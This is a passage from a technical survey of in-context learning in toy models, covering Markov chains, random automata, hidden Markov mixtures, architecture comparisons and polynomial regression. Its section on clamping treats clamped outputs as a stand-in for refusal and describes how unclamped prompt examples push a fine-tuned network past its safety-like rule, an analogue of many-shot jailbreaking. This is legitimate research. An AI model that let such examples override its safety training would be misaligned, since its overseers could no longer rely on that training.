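$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^5 (1-p)\, dp}{\int_0^1 p^4 (1-p)\, dp} = \frac{1/42}{1/30} = \frac57 \approx 0.71.$$

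This is $(4+1)/(5+2)$. In general, if there are $k$ possible symbols, symbol $i$ has occurred $N_i$ times before the current position, and $j$ followed it $c_{ij}$ times, the estimated probability of $j$ after $i$ is

$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}.$$

The added 1 reflects the prior and keeps the estimate away from 0 and 1.

Two simpler strategies give different answers. Copying the symbol that followed the previous A predicts B with certainty, so the loss is infinite if the next symbol is A. Counting single symbols gives six As and five Bs, so a similar formula puts the probability of B at 6/13, or 0.46. This count wrongly makes A more likely than B because it ignores the chain's tendency to alternate.

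In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on chains with two or three states, with a new chain for every sequence. Transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers came close to the best possible loss, while one-layer transformers didn't. By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous symbol, and the second attended to every symbol that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Averaging over these symbols gives the proportions in one row of the table. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head because it collects all earlier continuations instead of copying one.

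The average alone gives 4/5 in the example, so the network needs a way to add the prior. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) describes a result where a start-of-sequence token supplies the extra counts. If the second layer gives this token as much weight as two matches, and the token stands for half an A and half a B, the average becomes $(4 + 2 \cdot \tfrac12)/(5+2)$, which is exactly 5/7. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that when attention isn't perfectly sharp, the head also counts partial matches, where only some of the preceding symbols agree. Partial matches give a smoother estimate when exact ones are rare.

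Training went through three stages. The transformer first gave every symbol the same probability, then predicted from single-symbol counts, and after a long plateau quickly moved to pair counts. With chains of order 2, the model went through another stage, using counts of three-symbol sequences. That experiment used three heads per layer, and transformers with one head never got beyond pairs. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) cites a 2025 result that helps explain the plateaus. Predictors based on such counts are near-stationary points, where the slope of the training loss is almost zero.

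The single-symbol stage seems to slow training. Edelman and colleagues also trained transformers on chains where single-symbol counts contain no useful information. With two states, this happens when the chain is as likely to switch from A to B as from B to A, so both are equally common in the long run. These transformers learned pair counts much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. In Reddy's classification experiments, by contrast, removing the easy first stage made most runs fail. An easy partial solution can therefore speed up or delay the full one, depending on whether the two share any parts.

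Edelman and colleagues found another strange intermediate pattern, both in theory and in real transformers. As the first layer learned to look back one symbol, it also began to look back three and five symbols, but not two or four. Intuitively, if a chain mostly alternates between A and B, the symbols one and three places after an A are both usually B. If it mostly repeats the same symbol, both are usually A. Looking back three places therefore gives roughly the right answer for both types of chain, while looking back two places is misleading for the alternating type.

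Markov chains are the natural choice for studying how a network learns to estimate probabilities and in what order its strategies appear. They also allow an exact check because, as *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* points out, the best predictor for an order-1 chain needs only one row of counts. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes two limits of the original experiment: it used unlimited training data and didn't test whether the network still works when the chains come from a different distribution. In newer work, according to *Learning Source Structure*, Zhou and colleagues found that transformers with two or more layers can learn chains in which the number of relevant past symbols varies.

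### Languages from random automata

The next symbol in a Markov chain depends only on the last few symbols. A finite automaton's output can also depend on much earlier symbols, because the automaton moves between hidden internal states. For example, it might switch between two states whenever it produces an "a" and allow a "b" in only one of them. Whether "b" can come next then depends on whether the number of earlier "a"s is even or odd, which can't always be determined from a fixed window of recent symbols.

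*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces RegBench, a dataset built from such automata. Each automaton has 4 to 12 states and an alphabet of 4 to 18 symbols. Each state allows one to four equally likely symbols, each leading to another state. A prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, or about 380 symbols on average. The automata in the test prompts never occur in training, so a model must learn each language from the strings in the prompt.

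There is no known efficient way to compute the best prediction here, so the researchers compared the networks with n-gram models, which predict from counts of what followed the last few symbols, and with the Baum–Welch algorithm, which estimates the underlying automaton. They measured the total variation distance between predicted probabilities, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no symbol in common.

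Over the first 100 symbols, a 12-layer transformer's predictions were on average 0.36 away from the true probabilities, 0.31 from those of Baum–Welch, and 0.21 from those of an n-gram model that uses the last two symbols. A small network that received only the n-gram proportions and learned how to combine them came closest, at 0.16. The transformer therefore seems to approximate each language by counting n-grams rather than by inferring the automaton.

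Its attention patterns support this. In an 8-layer transformer, two early layers attended to the previous token, which let each position record the two symbols before it. A later layer then attended to whatever had followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues call this an n-gram head, which is an induction head that matches more than one symbol. If the network had identified the automaton's states, one would expect the head to prefer matches produced in the same state, but it didn't. However, probes could tell whether two positions shared a state, and they did this better with the transformer's activations than with those of other networks. The activations therefore contain some information about the automaton, though the transformer may not use it.

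The finding also led Akyürek, Wang and colleagues to add fixed n-gram heads to a transformer with 340 million parameters, which they trained on 7 billion tokens of text. The heads reduced its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 16.96 to 15.82. In another architecture, heads that matched up to three tokens reduced perplexity by 2.6%, compared with 0.7% for heads that matched only one. Longer matches are therefore useful in real text, at least for small models with little training.

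Random automata are a good choice for questions about structured sequences, such as how a model continues a made-up code or notation from a few samples. Their main drawback is that no optimal score is available for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much a model that scores well still has to learn.

### Mixtures of hidden Markov models

Every training sequence in the Markov-chain and automaton experiments requires the network to learn something new from its context. Most ordinary documents don't require this, but Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) built a toy model in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to show how in-context learning could still arise from them.

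Their documents come from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state follows a Markov chain and produces a visible symbol at each step. A document-level variable, called a concept, determines the transition probabilities. In a biography, for instance, a nationality tends to follow a name, and an occupation tends to follow the nationality. The training set, called GINC, has 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens in total, and each document follows one of five concepts. The networks learn only to predict the next token.

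Unlike the documents, each test prompt consists of up to 64 short, unrelated examples from one concept, with a separator between them, and the network has to complete the last one. A prompt might go from a name to a nationality and then straight to another name, which would be very unlikely in a biography. Xie and colleagues asked whether a network could recognise the concept despite these unnatural transitions.

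By Bayes' rule, each symbol within an example raises the log odds of the right concept by some average amount, while the joins between examples can lower them by at most a fixed amount per example. Xie and colleagues proved that if the average gain per example exceeds this maximum loss, predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows. Suppose each symbol adds 0.3 on average and the joins subtract at most 2 per example. Examples then need at least seven symbols for the gain to exceed the loss. With ten symbols, each example adds at least 1 on average, so ten examples multiply the odds in favour of the right concept by at least about $e^{10}$, or 22,000.

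In the experiments, accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. With 64 examples of ten symbols and a vocabulary of 50, a 12-layer transformer answered 81% correctly and a 16-layer one 85%, although both had the same loss on documents. Models with the same training loss can therefore differ in in-context learning, at least in this toy setting. The models also shared two weaknesses with GPT-3. Their accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points with the order of the same four examples, and in one version of the data it was lower with a few examples than with none.

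In-context learning disappeared when the training documents had only one concept or when their transitions were random. It also failed for concepts absent from training. The toy model therefore explains how a model can recognise a familiar task from a prompt, but not how it could learn a new one. This isn't surprising with only five concepts, because the regression networks needed many tasks before they could handle new ones.

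This class is well suited to studying how training on ordinary documents can prepare a model for prompts. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses it, together with RegBench, to study whether a network can compress a prompt's task into a single internal vector. The network formed such vectors without ever training on prompts, though its training included an extra objective to encourage them.

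### Which tasks tell architectures apart

Researchers often attribute transformers' success on these toy tasks to the attention mechanism. A task supports that explanation only if networks without attention do worse on it. Tong and Pehlevan tested this on the two most common toy tasks, linear regression and labelled classification. They compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons and with Mixers, which apply small perceptrons alternately across the positions of a prompt and within each position. All the networks had access to unlimited training data.

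With enough computation, all three types of network came close to the error of the best ridge regression in 8 dimensions. Transformers did slightly better when computation was limited. On classification with 2,048 classes, all three reached almost zero loss, and the plain perceptrons did slightly better with limited computation. All three also shifted from memorising tasks to learning in context as the number of tasks or classes grew, although transformers needed somewhat fewer tasks to do so on regression.

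On simple tasks from psychology, the perceptrons outperformed transformers while using less computation. In one task, the model had to pick the point that didn't belong with the other five. When that point was further away than in training, the perceptrons still found it, while the transformer's accuracy fell. A transformer's success on regression or classification therefore isn't evidence that attention is necessary for in-context learning, though it may still show how a transformer solves the task.

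The plain perceptrons' one clear weakness was regression with more than 26 examples, where their error approached that of always answering zero. A plain perceptron reads the whole prompt as one long vector, with separate weights for every position, so it has to learn separately how to use each example. Mixers share weights between positions and didn't have this problem. Plain perceptrons therefore do worse than transformers on long prompts, but this doesn't show that attention makes the difference.

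The table compares the accuracy of transformers with that of other networks on tasks with discrete symbols.

| Task | Transformer | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 100% | 97–100% |
| Threshold functions with simple weights | 85% | 72–85% |
| Nearest neighbour | 100% | 79–91% |
| Random automata, 2,500 training prompts | 93% | RetNet 80%, GLA 53% |
| Mixture of hidden Markov models, 50 symbols | 60–85%, by depth | LSTM 96% |

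The architectures perform almost equally on conjunctions. They differ more on the nearest-neighbour task, because the network has to retrieve one particular example out of many, and even more on random automata. RetNet and GLA compress earlier tokens into a running state of fixed size, while attention keeps every earlier token available. When Akyürek, Wang and colleagues gave RetNet and GLA n-gram heads that matched up to three symbols, their accuracy rose to 94% and 95%, so most of their deficit came from lacking a way to look up earlier matches.

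A simple count shows why copying text of any length is a demanding test. A string of 1,000 random letters from a 26-letter alphabet contains about 4,700 bits of information. A network whose running state can hold only 4,000 bits can't reproduce the string reliably, however well it has trained, whereas an induction head can repeat it one letter at a time. Short strings don't reveal this limit. Similarly, in the standard associative recall task, which asks for the symbol that appeared with a given label, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues found that nine of ten architectures succeeded with 5,000 training prompts. They note that Arora and colleagues saw clearer differences with more than 1,000 symbols and several queries per prompt. (A later section covers recall by label in time series.)

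On the hidden Markov mixtures, an LSTM, an older recurrent network, beat transformers with up to four times as many parameters. Xie and colleagues suggest that its step-by-step updates resemble a hidden Markov model. But LSTMs never learned in context from the handwritten characters used by Chan and colleagues, so architectures can't be ranked in general from a single toy task. Comparing architectures by their number of layers can also be misleading. *Learning Source Structure* reports that one layer of Mamba can produce the smoothed pair counts for a Markov chain, whereas attention-only transformers needed two layers. Mamba layers include a short convolution that mixes neighbouring symbols, which probably replaces the first attention layer. Differences between small networks may also disappear at billions of parameters, which would need to be tested on real language models.

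### How far copying explains in-context learning

These classes have features of text that regression lacks: repeated symbols, order, uncertain continuations and, in the hidden Markov mixtures, training on documents instead of prompts. However, their symbols have no meaning. In a Markov chain, A is no more similar to B than to C, so an earlier A helps to predict what follows the current A but not what follows B. In text, a sentence about a cat is also evidence about dogs. Classes built on exact matches therefore make copying look more important than it is in text.

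Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training two language models, each with a billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens of text. For one model, they left out the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, meaning every token that completed a pair already seen in the context. That model therefore had much less training signal for copying. The excluded tokens made up 31.7% of the total, which shows that copying is useful for predicting real text.

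The change suppressed copying. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the modified model with 13.3%. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, reached 93.5%, so having fewer tokens to learn from didn't cause the loss of copying.

Şahin and colleagues then tested the models on 34 tasks whose answers have to come from the model's own knowledge, such as naming the capital of Egypt after examples for Greece and China. With five examples per prompt, the modified model scored 19.5% on average and the ordinary one 20.6%. In some of these tasks, the right answer appears in another example, so a model can succeed by copying it. When the researchers excluded such examples, the modified model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. Copying had helped the ordinary model in the first test and probably misled it in the second.

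This is good evidence that few-shot learning doesn't depend on strong induction heads, but it doesn't show that induction heads are irrelevant. The modified model still had some weak ones, and both models were small and got most questions wrong. The main comparison also used a single random seed, although a larger pair with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

The same experiment casts doubt on Olsson and colleagues' score, which compares the loss early and late in a text. In the ordinary model, this score improved suddenly when induction heads formed. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that no induction head could predict, the sudden improvement vanished and the two models' scores were statistically indistinguishable. The original score thus mainly measures copying. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that induction heads are distinct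 from, but correlated with, function-vector heads, which carry information about the task as a whole. Şahin and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that function-vector heads matter more for few-shot tasks.

To avoid this bias in a symbolic toy model, an experimenter could give each symbol several interchangeable forms and never use the same form twice in a prompt. The network would then have to learn which forms belong together and store this in its weights before counting could help. In the Markov chain above, the counts and the best predictor would stay the same, but a head that matched only identical symbols would have no matches to copy from.

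## Polynomials in one variable as a model of prompting, fine-tuning and refusal

After pretraining a language model, developers usually fine-tune it, put instructions before the user's text and train it to refuse some requests. At a workshop of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Wilcoxson and colleagues argued that linear regression, sparse linear functions, decision trees and small neural networks lack the structure needed to study any of these steps. They proposed using polynomials in one variable instead to study fine-tuning, alignment (making a model's outputs conform to what its developers want) and jailbreaking (getting a model to do what it was trained to refuse).

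Their small transformer does reproduce several behaviours of language models. It is much less clear that linear regression could not have done the same.

### Building the class

The targets are sums of Chebyshev polynomials, each of which comes from the two before it:

$$T_0(x) = 1, \qquad T_1(x) = x, \qquad T_{n+1}(x) = 2x\,T_n(x) - T_{n-1}(x).$$

The rule gives $T_2 = 2x^2 - 1$, then $T_3 = 4x^3 - 3x$, and so on. To make a task, Wilcoxson and colleagues pick a maximum degree $b$ between 0 and 11, with each equally likely, and draw the coefficients of

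$$p(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{b} c_i\, T_i(x)$$

from a standard Gaussian. The inputs are single numbers, spread evenly between −1 and 1.

High powers of $x$ are nearly indistinguishable, which is a good reason to use Chebyshev polynomials instead. On evenly spread inputs, $x^8$ and $x^{10}$ have a correlation of 0.994, while $T_8$ and $T_{10}$ have one of −0.34. *PolyGround*, a web article about the same project, gives a weaker reason, which is that Chebyshev polynomials stay between −1 and 1, so a few huge outputs can't dominate the loss. The ordinary powers $x, x^2, x^3, \dots$ also stay in that range for these inputs. Chebyshev polynomials also make the spread of outputs more even across the interval. By the paper's variance formula, the standard deviation of $p(x)$ is close to 1.87 over most of the interval and rises to 2.55 at its ends. With powers and the same coefficients, it would rise from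 1 in the middle to 2.55 at the ends. The pretrained network therefore gains little from remembering typical outputs at particular inputs, which matters for the fine-tuning experiments.

The learner has 6 layers, internal vectors of 128 numbers and 1.2 million parameters, about an eighth as many as the transformer of Garg and colleagues. It trained for 3 million steps on prompts with up to 81 examples, which took 21 hours on one consumer graphics card.

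The baselines are least squares and ridge regression on the twelve values $T_0(x), \dots, T_{11}(x)$. Since there is no noise, 12 examples determine any polynomial in the class, and least squares is exact with 12 or more. The transformer did better than both baselines with few examples. With many, it did slightly worse than least squares, because a trained network rarely reaches an error of exactly zero.

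Wilcoxson and colleagues take the early advantage as a sign of better conditioning, meaning that the network's fit is less sensitive to small changes in the examples. A simpler possibility is that the network has learned how often each degree occurs. The baselines always fit a polynomial of degree 11, but most targets have a lower degree. If the target has degree 6, seven examples determine it and an eighth confirms that no higher degree is needed. After eight examples, the best possible predictor has identified the function exactly in 7 of 12 prompts, while a degree-11 fit still has four more coefficients than examples. A baseline that averages over the twelve degrees would show how close the network comes to the optimum.

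### Two ways to tune a frozen network

Full fine-tuning is expensive for a large model, so Wilcoxson and colleagues compare two cheaper methods that leave the original weights frozen.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a small trainable correction to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$. If a layer normally computes $W_0 x$, it now computes

$$W_0\,x + BAx,$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. The width of $B$, called the rank, is 4 in these experiments. In a network of this design, each layer's main attention matrix has 384 rows and 128 columns, or 49,152 entries. The correction needs only $4 \cdot (384 + 128) = 2{,}048$ numbers. Six layers make 12,288, which is the number of trainable parameters that the paper reports.

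A soft prompt is a sequence of trainable vectors placed before the real examples. The vectors have the same size as the network's internal vectors but need not correspond to any possible input. Fifty soft pairs consist of 100 vectors of 128 numbers each, or 12,800 trainable parameters, so the two methods train almost the same number of parameters.

The new task uses degree-5 polynomials whose first few coefficients equal 1 in every prompt, and the rest are random. The number of fixed coefficients ranges from zero to five. Both methods were trained for about a million steps, then tested on prompts with up to 31 examples.

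LoRA did better overall than soft prompts. Soft prompts improved as more coefficients were fixed, and worked best with five fixed. With none fixed, they made the network much worse than it was before tuning. Other learning rates changed the amount of damage but did not eliminate it.

### Why five fixed coefficients suit a soft prompt

With five coefficients fixed, every target has the form

$$p(x) = 1 + T_1(x) + T_2(x) + T_3(x) + T_4(x) + c_5\,T_5(x).$$

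Two such polynomials differ by a multiple of $T_5(x)$, so all the curves pass through the same five points, where $T_5(x)$ is zero.

| Input | −0.951 | −0.588 | 0 | 0.588 | 0.951 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of every target | 0.58 | 0.25 | 1.00 | −0.48 | 3.66 |

Suppose that someone put these five points at the start of the prompt as ordinary examples. They determine the first five coefficients, all of which must be 1. They contain no information about $c_5$, because $T_5$ is zero at each of them, so it is still a standard Gaussian. For a predictor that has already settled on degree 5, the five points therefore turn the pretraining distribution into exactly the new task. (This calculation isn't in the paper.)

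The five points also help a predictor that is still unsure of the degree. They reduce the number of examples it needs from seven (six to determine the polynomial and one to rule out higher degrees) to two. A learner that had stored the whole family in its weights would need only one. For example, if the prompt shows the input 0.5 with output 0.5, then $c_5 = 2$, because the fixed part contributes −0.5 at that input and $T_5(0.5)$ is 0.5.

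With one to four coefficients fixed, the curves have no point in common. At a shared point, at least two neighbouring Chebyshev polynomials would have to be zero. By the recursion, all earlier ones would then be zero there too, including $T_0$, which is impossible because $T_0$ is always 1. The typical height of the curves still varies with $x$, so a soft prompt can help, but no set of ordinary examples fits every target.

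If no coefficient is fixed, anything in the prefix that works like an example makes predictions worse. A prefix equivalent to the point (0, 1) would pull every prediction near zero towards 1, although the true outputs there have a standard deviation of 1.73. The ideal prefix would leave the predictions unchanged. Wilcoxson and colleagues suggest that the network has to learn to ignore 50 randomly initialised pairs and gains little by doing so. The gain is small because the main thing to learn is that no polynomial has a degree above 5, and knowing this only lets even an ideal predictor use six examples instead of seven.

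*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general explanation. It treats a pretrained network as a Bayesian predictor and a prefix as extra evidence. A prefix can make the predictor put nearly all its probability on one task from its training, but often can't make its predictions match a particular mixture of tasks.

They tested this by training a small transformer on tosses of coins with every possible bias, then tuning it with soft prompts and with LoRA. For a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a soft prompt of six vectors was enough for optimal predictions, but no sequence of six actual tosses was. (After six tosses, the ideal pretrained predictor gives heads a probability of 1/8 if none were heads and 2/8 if one was.) For a mixture of two coins, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time, no prefix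 reached the optimum, even with 25 vectors, but LoRA did. After ten heads in a row, the best predictor for the two coins assigns nearly all probability to the second coin and puts the chance of another head at 0.8. The untuned predictor puts it at 11/12, and more heads would keep moving it towards 1. Extra tosses in front of the sequence can shift or slow this movement but can't make the predictions settle at 0.2 or 0.8, depending on the coin.

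The polynomial tasks always contain many functions, so under this theory LoRA should have an advantage. The case with five fixed coefficients is a favourable exception, because ordinary examples happen to isolate the right family. Genewein and colleagues allow for such exceptions.

It is unknown whether the soft prompts in the polynomial experiment represent the five shared points. Wilcoxson and colleagues examined soft prompts more closely with two fixed coefficients and only two soft pairs. The trained vectors were about four times as long as the closest vectors that real examples could produce, and replacing them with those vectors destroyed the benefit. Halving the length of the trained vectors did little damage, but lengthening them did a lot. The researchers cite similar findings in language models. However, with two fixed coefficients there are no shared points to represent, so the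 question has to be tested in the case with five. An experimenter could put the five points from the table into the prompt of the untuned network. If they helped about as much as 50 trained pairs, the soft prompt would probably only be supplying examples.

The researchers also added noise to the outputs during fine-tuning, though the network had been pretrained without any. Soft prompts still improved on the untuned network, but they never beat ridge regression, which has no information about the fixed coefficients. With no coefficients fixed, LoRA matched the best ridge estimator. This fits the earlier evidence from linear regression that a network stores the ridge penalty in its weights, which LoRA can change and a soft prompt can't.

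The comparison isn't entirely fair, even with equal parameter counts. LoRA directly changes the calculation in every layer, while a soft prompt can affect later layers only through attention to the prefix. The ranking agrees with results on language models, as Wilcoxson and colleagues note, but it may reflect this general difference more than anything specific to polynomials.

### Clamping as a stand-in for refusal

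To imitate refusal, the researchers clamp the outputs at 0.5, which changes the target from $p(x)$ to

$$\min(p(x),\, 0.5).$$

They compare this to a model that answers questions as long as the answer isn't too toxic or offensive.

One example is $p(x) = 0.8\,T_1(x) + 0.4\,T_2(x)$. At $x = 0.9$, $T_1$ is 0.9 and $T_2$ is 0.62, so $p(0.9) = 0.72 + 0.248 = 0.968$, and the clamped target is 0.5. At $x = -0.9$, $p(-0.9) = -0.72 + 0.248 = -0.472$, which clamping doesn't change. The curve crosses the threshold at $x = 0.673$, so clamping affects about 16% of the interval. Over the whole class, it affects roughly 40% of outputs, so refusal is far more common than one would want in a general-purpose assistant.

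**Learning from examples alone.** The network's pretraining data included no clamped polynomials. When the outputs in its prompt were clamped, its predictions followed them fairly well, and more closely with more examples. In one case with a degree-4 polynomial and 25 examples, nine of them clamped, the predicted curve looked like a smoothed version of the correct one. A tiny two-layer network did much worse than networks with four or eight layers.

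The predictions could go back above the threshold where the prompt had no examples nearby, as often happens at the ends of the interval. Wilcoxson and colleagues conclude that the network isn't really learning the new behaviour. Their regression baseline supports this, since it also follows clamped outputs well when there are enough of them. A polynomial of degree 11 is flexible enough to fit a flat-topped curve wherever there are points to fit.

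Clamped examples also made predictions below the threshold worse than unclamped examples did, although the targets there are the same. This too is what one would expect of a network that fits a smooth curve. The clamped target has a corner at the threshold, and a smooth curve that follows it will be slightly wrong on both sides. A learner that had worked out the rule would avoid this error. In the case with 25 examples, 16 are unclamped, and five of those are enough to determine a degree-4 polynomial, so the learner could fit them exactly and then cut the result off at 0.5, even at the ends of the interval.

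**Learning from fine-tuning.** A four-layer network was then trained for 150,000 steps on clamped polynomials, with a heavy extra penalty at points above the threshold. It learned to clamp and beat the regression baseline, with the largest gains on high-degree polynomials.

The researchers next gave this fine-tuned network prompts containing unclamped examples and asked for the output at a point where $p(x)$ is above the threshold. The network gave an output above 0.5 more often when the prompt contained more of these examples. Language models likewise tend to depart from their safety training more often when a prompt contains more examples of the behaviour they are supposed to avoid.

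In this toy model, the clamping rule makes an output of 0.9 impossible. A predictor that considered only whether or not the rule applies to the whole prompt would therefore abandon the rule after a single example with that output. The network changed more gradually, so it doesn't seem to treat the examples as evidence for or against a rule in this way.

Part of the trend also has a less interesting cause. With no examples, the best guess at a clamped output is about −0.5, well below the threshold, so the network would appear to follow the rule without applying it. With more examples, the network can infer that $p(x)$ is high, and only then does it have a high output to suppress. Comparing unclamped prompts with clamped prompts of the same length, using the same polynomials and queries, would separate the two effects. The difference in how often the output exceeds 0.5 measures the effect of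 the unclamped examples themselves. Plotting the full range of errors would also help, because the paper's alignment plots show the median over 1,000 polynomials, which hides failures on fewer than half of them.

### Does linear regression lack the structure?

Polynomial regression is linear regression on fixed features. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of twelve values $T_0(x), \dots, T_{11}(x)$, then $p(x)$ is the dot product of $\phi(x)$ with the coefficients. Wilcoxson and colleagues describe their class as linear regression with an implicit change of inputs. It has the same form as the class Guo and colleagues built from a fixed neural network and a varying linear map.

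Both modifications also work without polynomials. In plain linear regression, an experimenter can set the first few entries of $w$ to 1 in every prompt, or replace $w^\top x$ with $\min(w^\top x, 0.5)$. The earlier symmetry argument explains why the transformer's weights have little to store about the original class, but fixing even one entry of $w$ breaks that symmetry.

Soft prompts would be easier to interpret in plain linear regression. If an example's input has a 1 in the third position and zeros elsewhere, its output gives the third weight directly. If $n$ weights always equal 1, then $n$ ordinary examples of this kind turn the pretraining distribution into the new task, whatever $n$ is. With polynomials this works only when five coefficients are fixed, because a single number $x$ sets all the features at once. Soft prompts should therefore improve more steadily in plain linear regression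 as the number of fixed weights grows. If they didn't, that would count against the explanation in terms of shared points.

Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) study fine-tuning in this setting in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*. They pretrain a single layer of linear attention on ordinary linear regression, then fine-tune it to predict the outputs of one function, with weights $\theta_0$, from a prompt with no examples. The table applies their formulas to five-dimensional inputs, a $\theta_0$ of length 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. The lowest possible error is then 0.1, and always answering zero gives an error of 1.1.

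| What is fine-tuned | $\theta_0$, no examples | $\theta_0$, very many examples | $-\theta_0$, very many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All attention weights | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Value matrix only | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Value matrix, also training on prompts with examples | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Fine-tuning all the weights lets the layer predict perfectly without examples, but it becomes useless when the prompt contains many, even for the function it was fine-tuned on. The layer stores $\theta_0$ in its value matrix, which determines what attention passes on, and stops comparing the query with the examples. It therefore averages over all the inputs in the prompt, and that average tends to zero as the number of inputs grows. Freezing the part that makes the comparisons preserves the layer's ability to learn from examples, and fine-tuning still greatly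 improves its performance without them. Lee and colleagues saw the same tendencies when they fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters.

This is a systematic study of fine-tuning in a class that Wilcoxson and colleagues call too unstructured for such a study. It also covers how much fine-tuning on one family harms learning outside it, which their own experiment doesn't measure.

Prompting is possible in linear regression too. In Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, a prompt can begin with a description of the task, in the form of a guess at the weight vector. The guess has a precision $c$, the inverse of its variance in each direction. Suppose the outputs have noise of variance 1 and nothing else is known about the $d$ weights. The description alone leaves an error of $d/c$, and $t$ examples alone leave an error of $d/(t-d-1)$.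 The two are equal when

$$t = c + d + 1,$$

so a description with precision 10 is worth 16 examples in five dimensions. The best predictor in their experiment, which starts with a little more knowledge, got a benefit equal to 16.1 examples from it, and a transformer trained on such prompts got 14.3. If a description concerns the wrong task one time in ten, its value without any examples falls to about 5 at most, however precise it is. Networks that had trained on such unreliable descriptions went on discounting them even when every test description was right.

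Wilcoxson and colleagues state their claim too strongly, because linear regression and polynomials both need a small addition before they can be used to study fine-tuning, clamping or descriptions.

### What the polynomials add

The most obvious advantage of polynomials in one variable is that one can plot them. A single plot shows the target, the examples, the prediction, and everywhere the prediction differs from the target. The failure at the ends of the interval is easy to see, whereas finding such a failure in 20 dimensions would take a deliberate search.

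The features also give the network something to store, because it has to turn one number into the values of twelve curves. Recent theory shows that transformers can do this. *Efficient and Minimax-optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* proves that a small transformer can build polynomial features, weighted towards examples near the query, and then run gradient descent on them. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2026) covers functions that lie close to a polynomial, using a construction that needs one attention head per example in the prompt. These results show only what is possible, and Wilcoxson and colleagues didn't look inside their network, so it isn't known whether it computes Chebyshev polynomials, some other set of features or neither.

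Polynomial classes are nested by degree, since every polynomial of degree 5 also belongs to the class of polynomials of degree at most 11. The lower-degree classes are therefore natural narrower families for fine-tuning. Setting some of the weights to zero gives nested families in linear regression too, but limiting the degree of a polynomial visibly makes the curve smoother.

With only one input, twenty-five random examples divide the interval into gaps that average less than 0.08 wide, so a learner can often do well by joining neighbouring points. Such a learner would follow clamped outputs near the examples and fail where there are none, as the network did. The paper has no nearest-neighbour or interpolation baseline. Clamped linear functions in 20 dimensions would be a harder and more informative test, because hardly any query there has a close neighbour. A plain linear fit to the clamped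 examples wouldn't clamp its predictions, so a network that did would have had to learn something about the rule.

### How far clamping resembles refusal

A clamped output is still an answer, a lower number on the same scale as the others, and an unclamped polynomial can also take the value 0.5. When a language model refuses, it gives a different kind of response, such as an explanation of why it won't help.

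Failing to clamp makes little difference near the threshold. If $p(x)$ is 0.51, the squared error is only 0.0001, so training puts almost no pressure on the network to locate the threshold exactly. A refusal policy, by contrast, is most difficult at the boundary, where two similar requests should get entirely different responses.

Clamping and refusal also have different triggers. Clamping depends on the value of the answer, so a network has to estimate $p(x)$ before suppressing it, whereas a language model can often refuse based on the request alone. A closer imitation would give the network a separate output for refusing and make refusal depend on the input, for example on whether $x$ is above 0.6. This doesn't require polynomials, but their plots would make the results easy to read.

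The prompts in this toy also contain no instructions. The nearest thing to one is a soft prompt, which is produced by training and which no user could write. The chain-of-thought prompts described earlier, used with neural-network targets, show worked steps but do not tell the model what to do. The descriptions of Nguyen and colleagues are closer to an instruction and would be easy to add. An experimenter could put the threshold in the first vector of each prompt and train a transformer on prompts with many different thresholds. The experimenter could then measure how many unclamped examples are needed to outweigh a stated threshold, and whether that number depends on how reliable the stated thresholds were in training.

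Wilcoxson and colleagues argue that clamping is worth studying by plotting its success against the number of examples, next to published curves for translation, summarisation and planning by language models. They rescale each curve so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, and the rescaled curves all rise together. But a task that improves from 30% to 31% then covers the same range as one that improves from 10% to 90%. Any curves that rise steadily will look alike when rescaled this way, so the match shows only that more examples help in every case.

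The paper acknowledges this weakness, listing "establishing relevance between our results and LLMs beyond parallel and similar behavior" as a core limitation. One stronger form of evidence would be a prediction made first in the toy model and then confirmed in a language model. For instance, the account of shared points predicts that soft prompts should do best, compared with LoRA, on families of language tasks where the same few examples are correct for every task.

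### Later work with polynomials

Later papers on polynomials address other questions, so the tuning and clamping results appear to come from a single workshop paper with small networks. In the closest successor, *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained a separate 12-layer transformer for each degree from 1 to 6, using ordinary powers of $x$ with coefficients between −1 and 1. All six were almost perfect on polynomials like those in training, which confirms that transformers can learn the class.

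Errors rose steeply with larger coefficients at every degree. Beyond a certain size, the predictions stopped following the target and levelled off at fixed limits. The first author had earlier seen such limits with linear functions, and layer normalisation just before the read-out seemed a likely cause. The new experiments test this by training another network without that final normalisation. The table gives mean squared errors for degree 1 and, for comparison, the error from always answering zero.

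| Largest coefficient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
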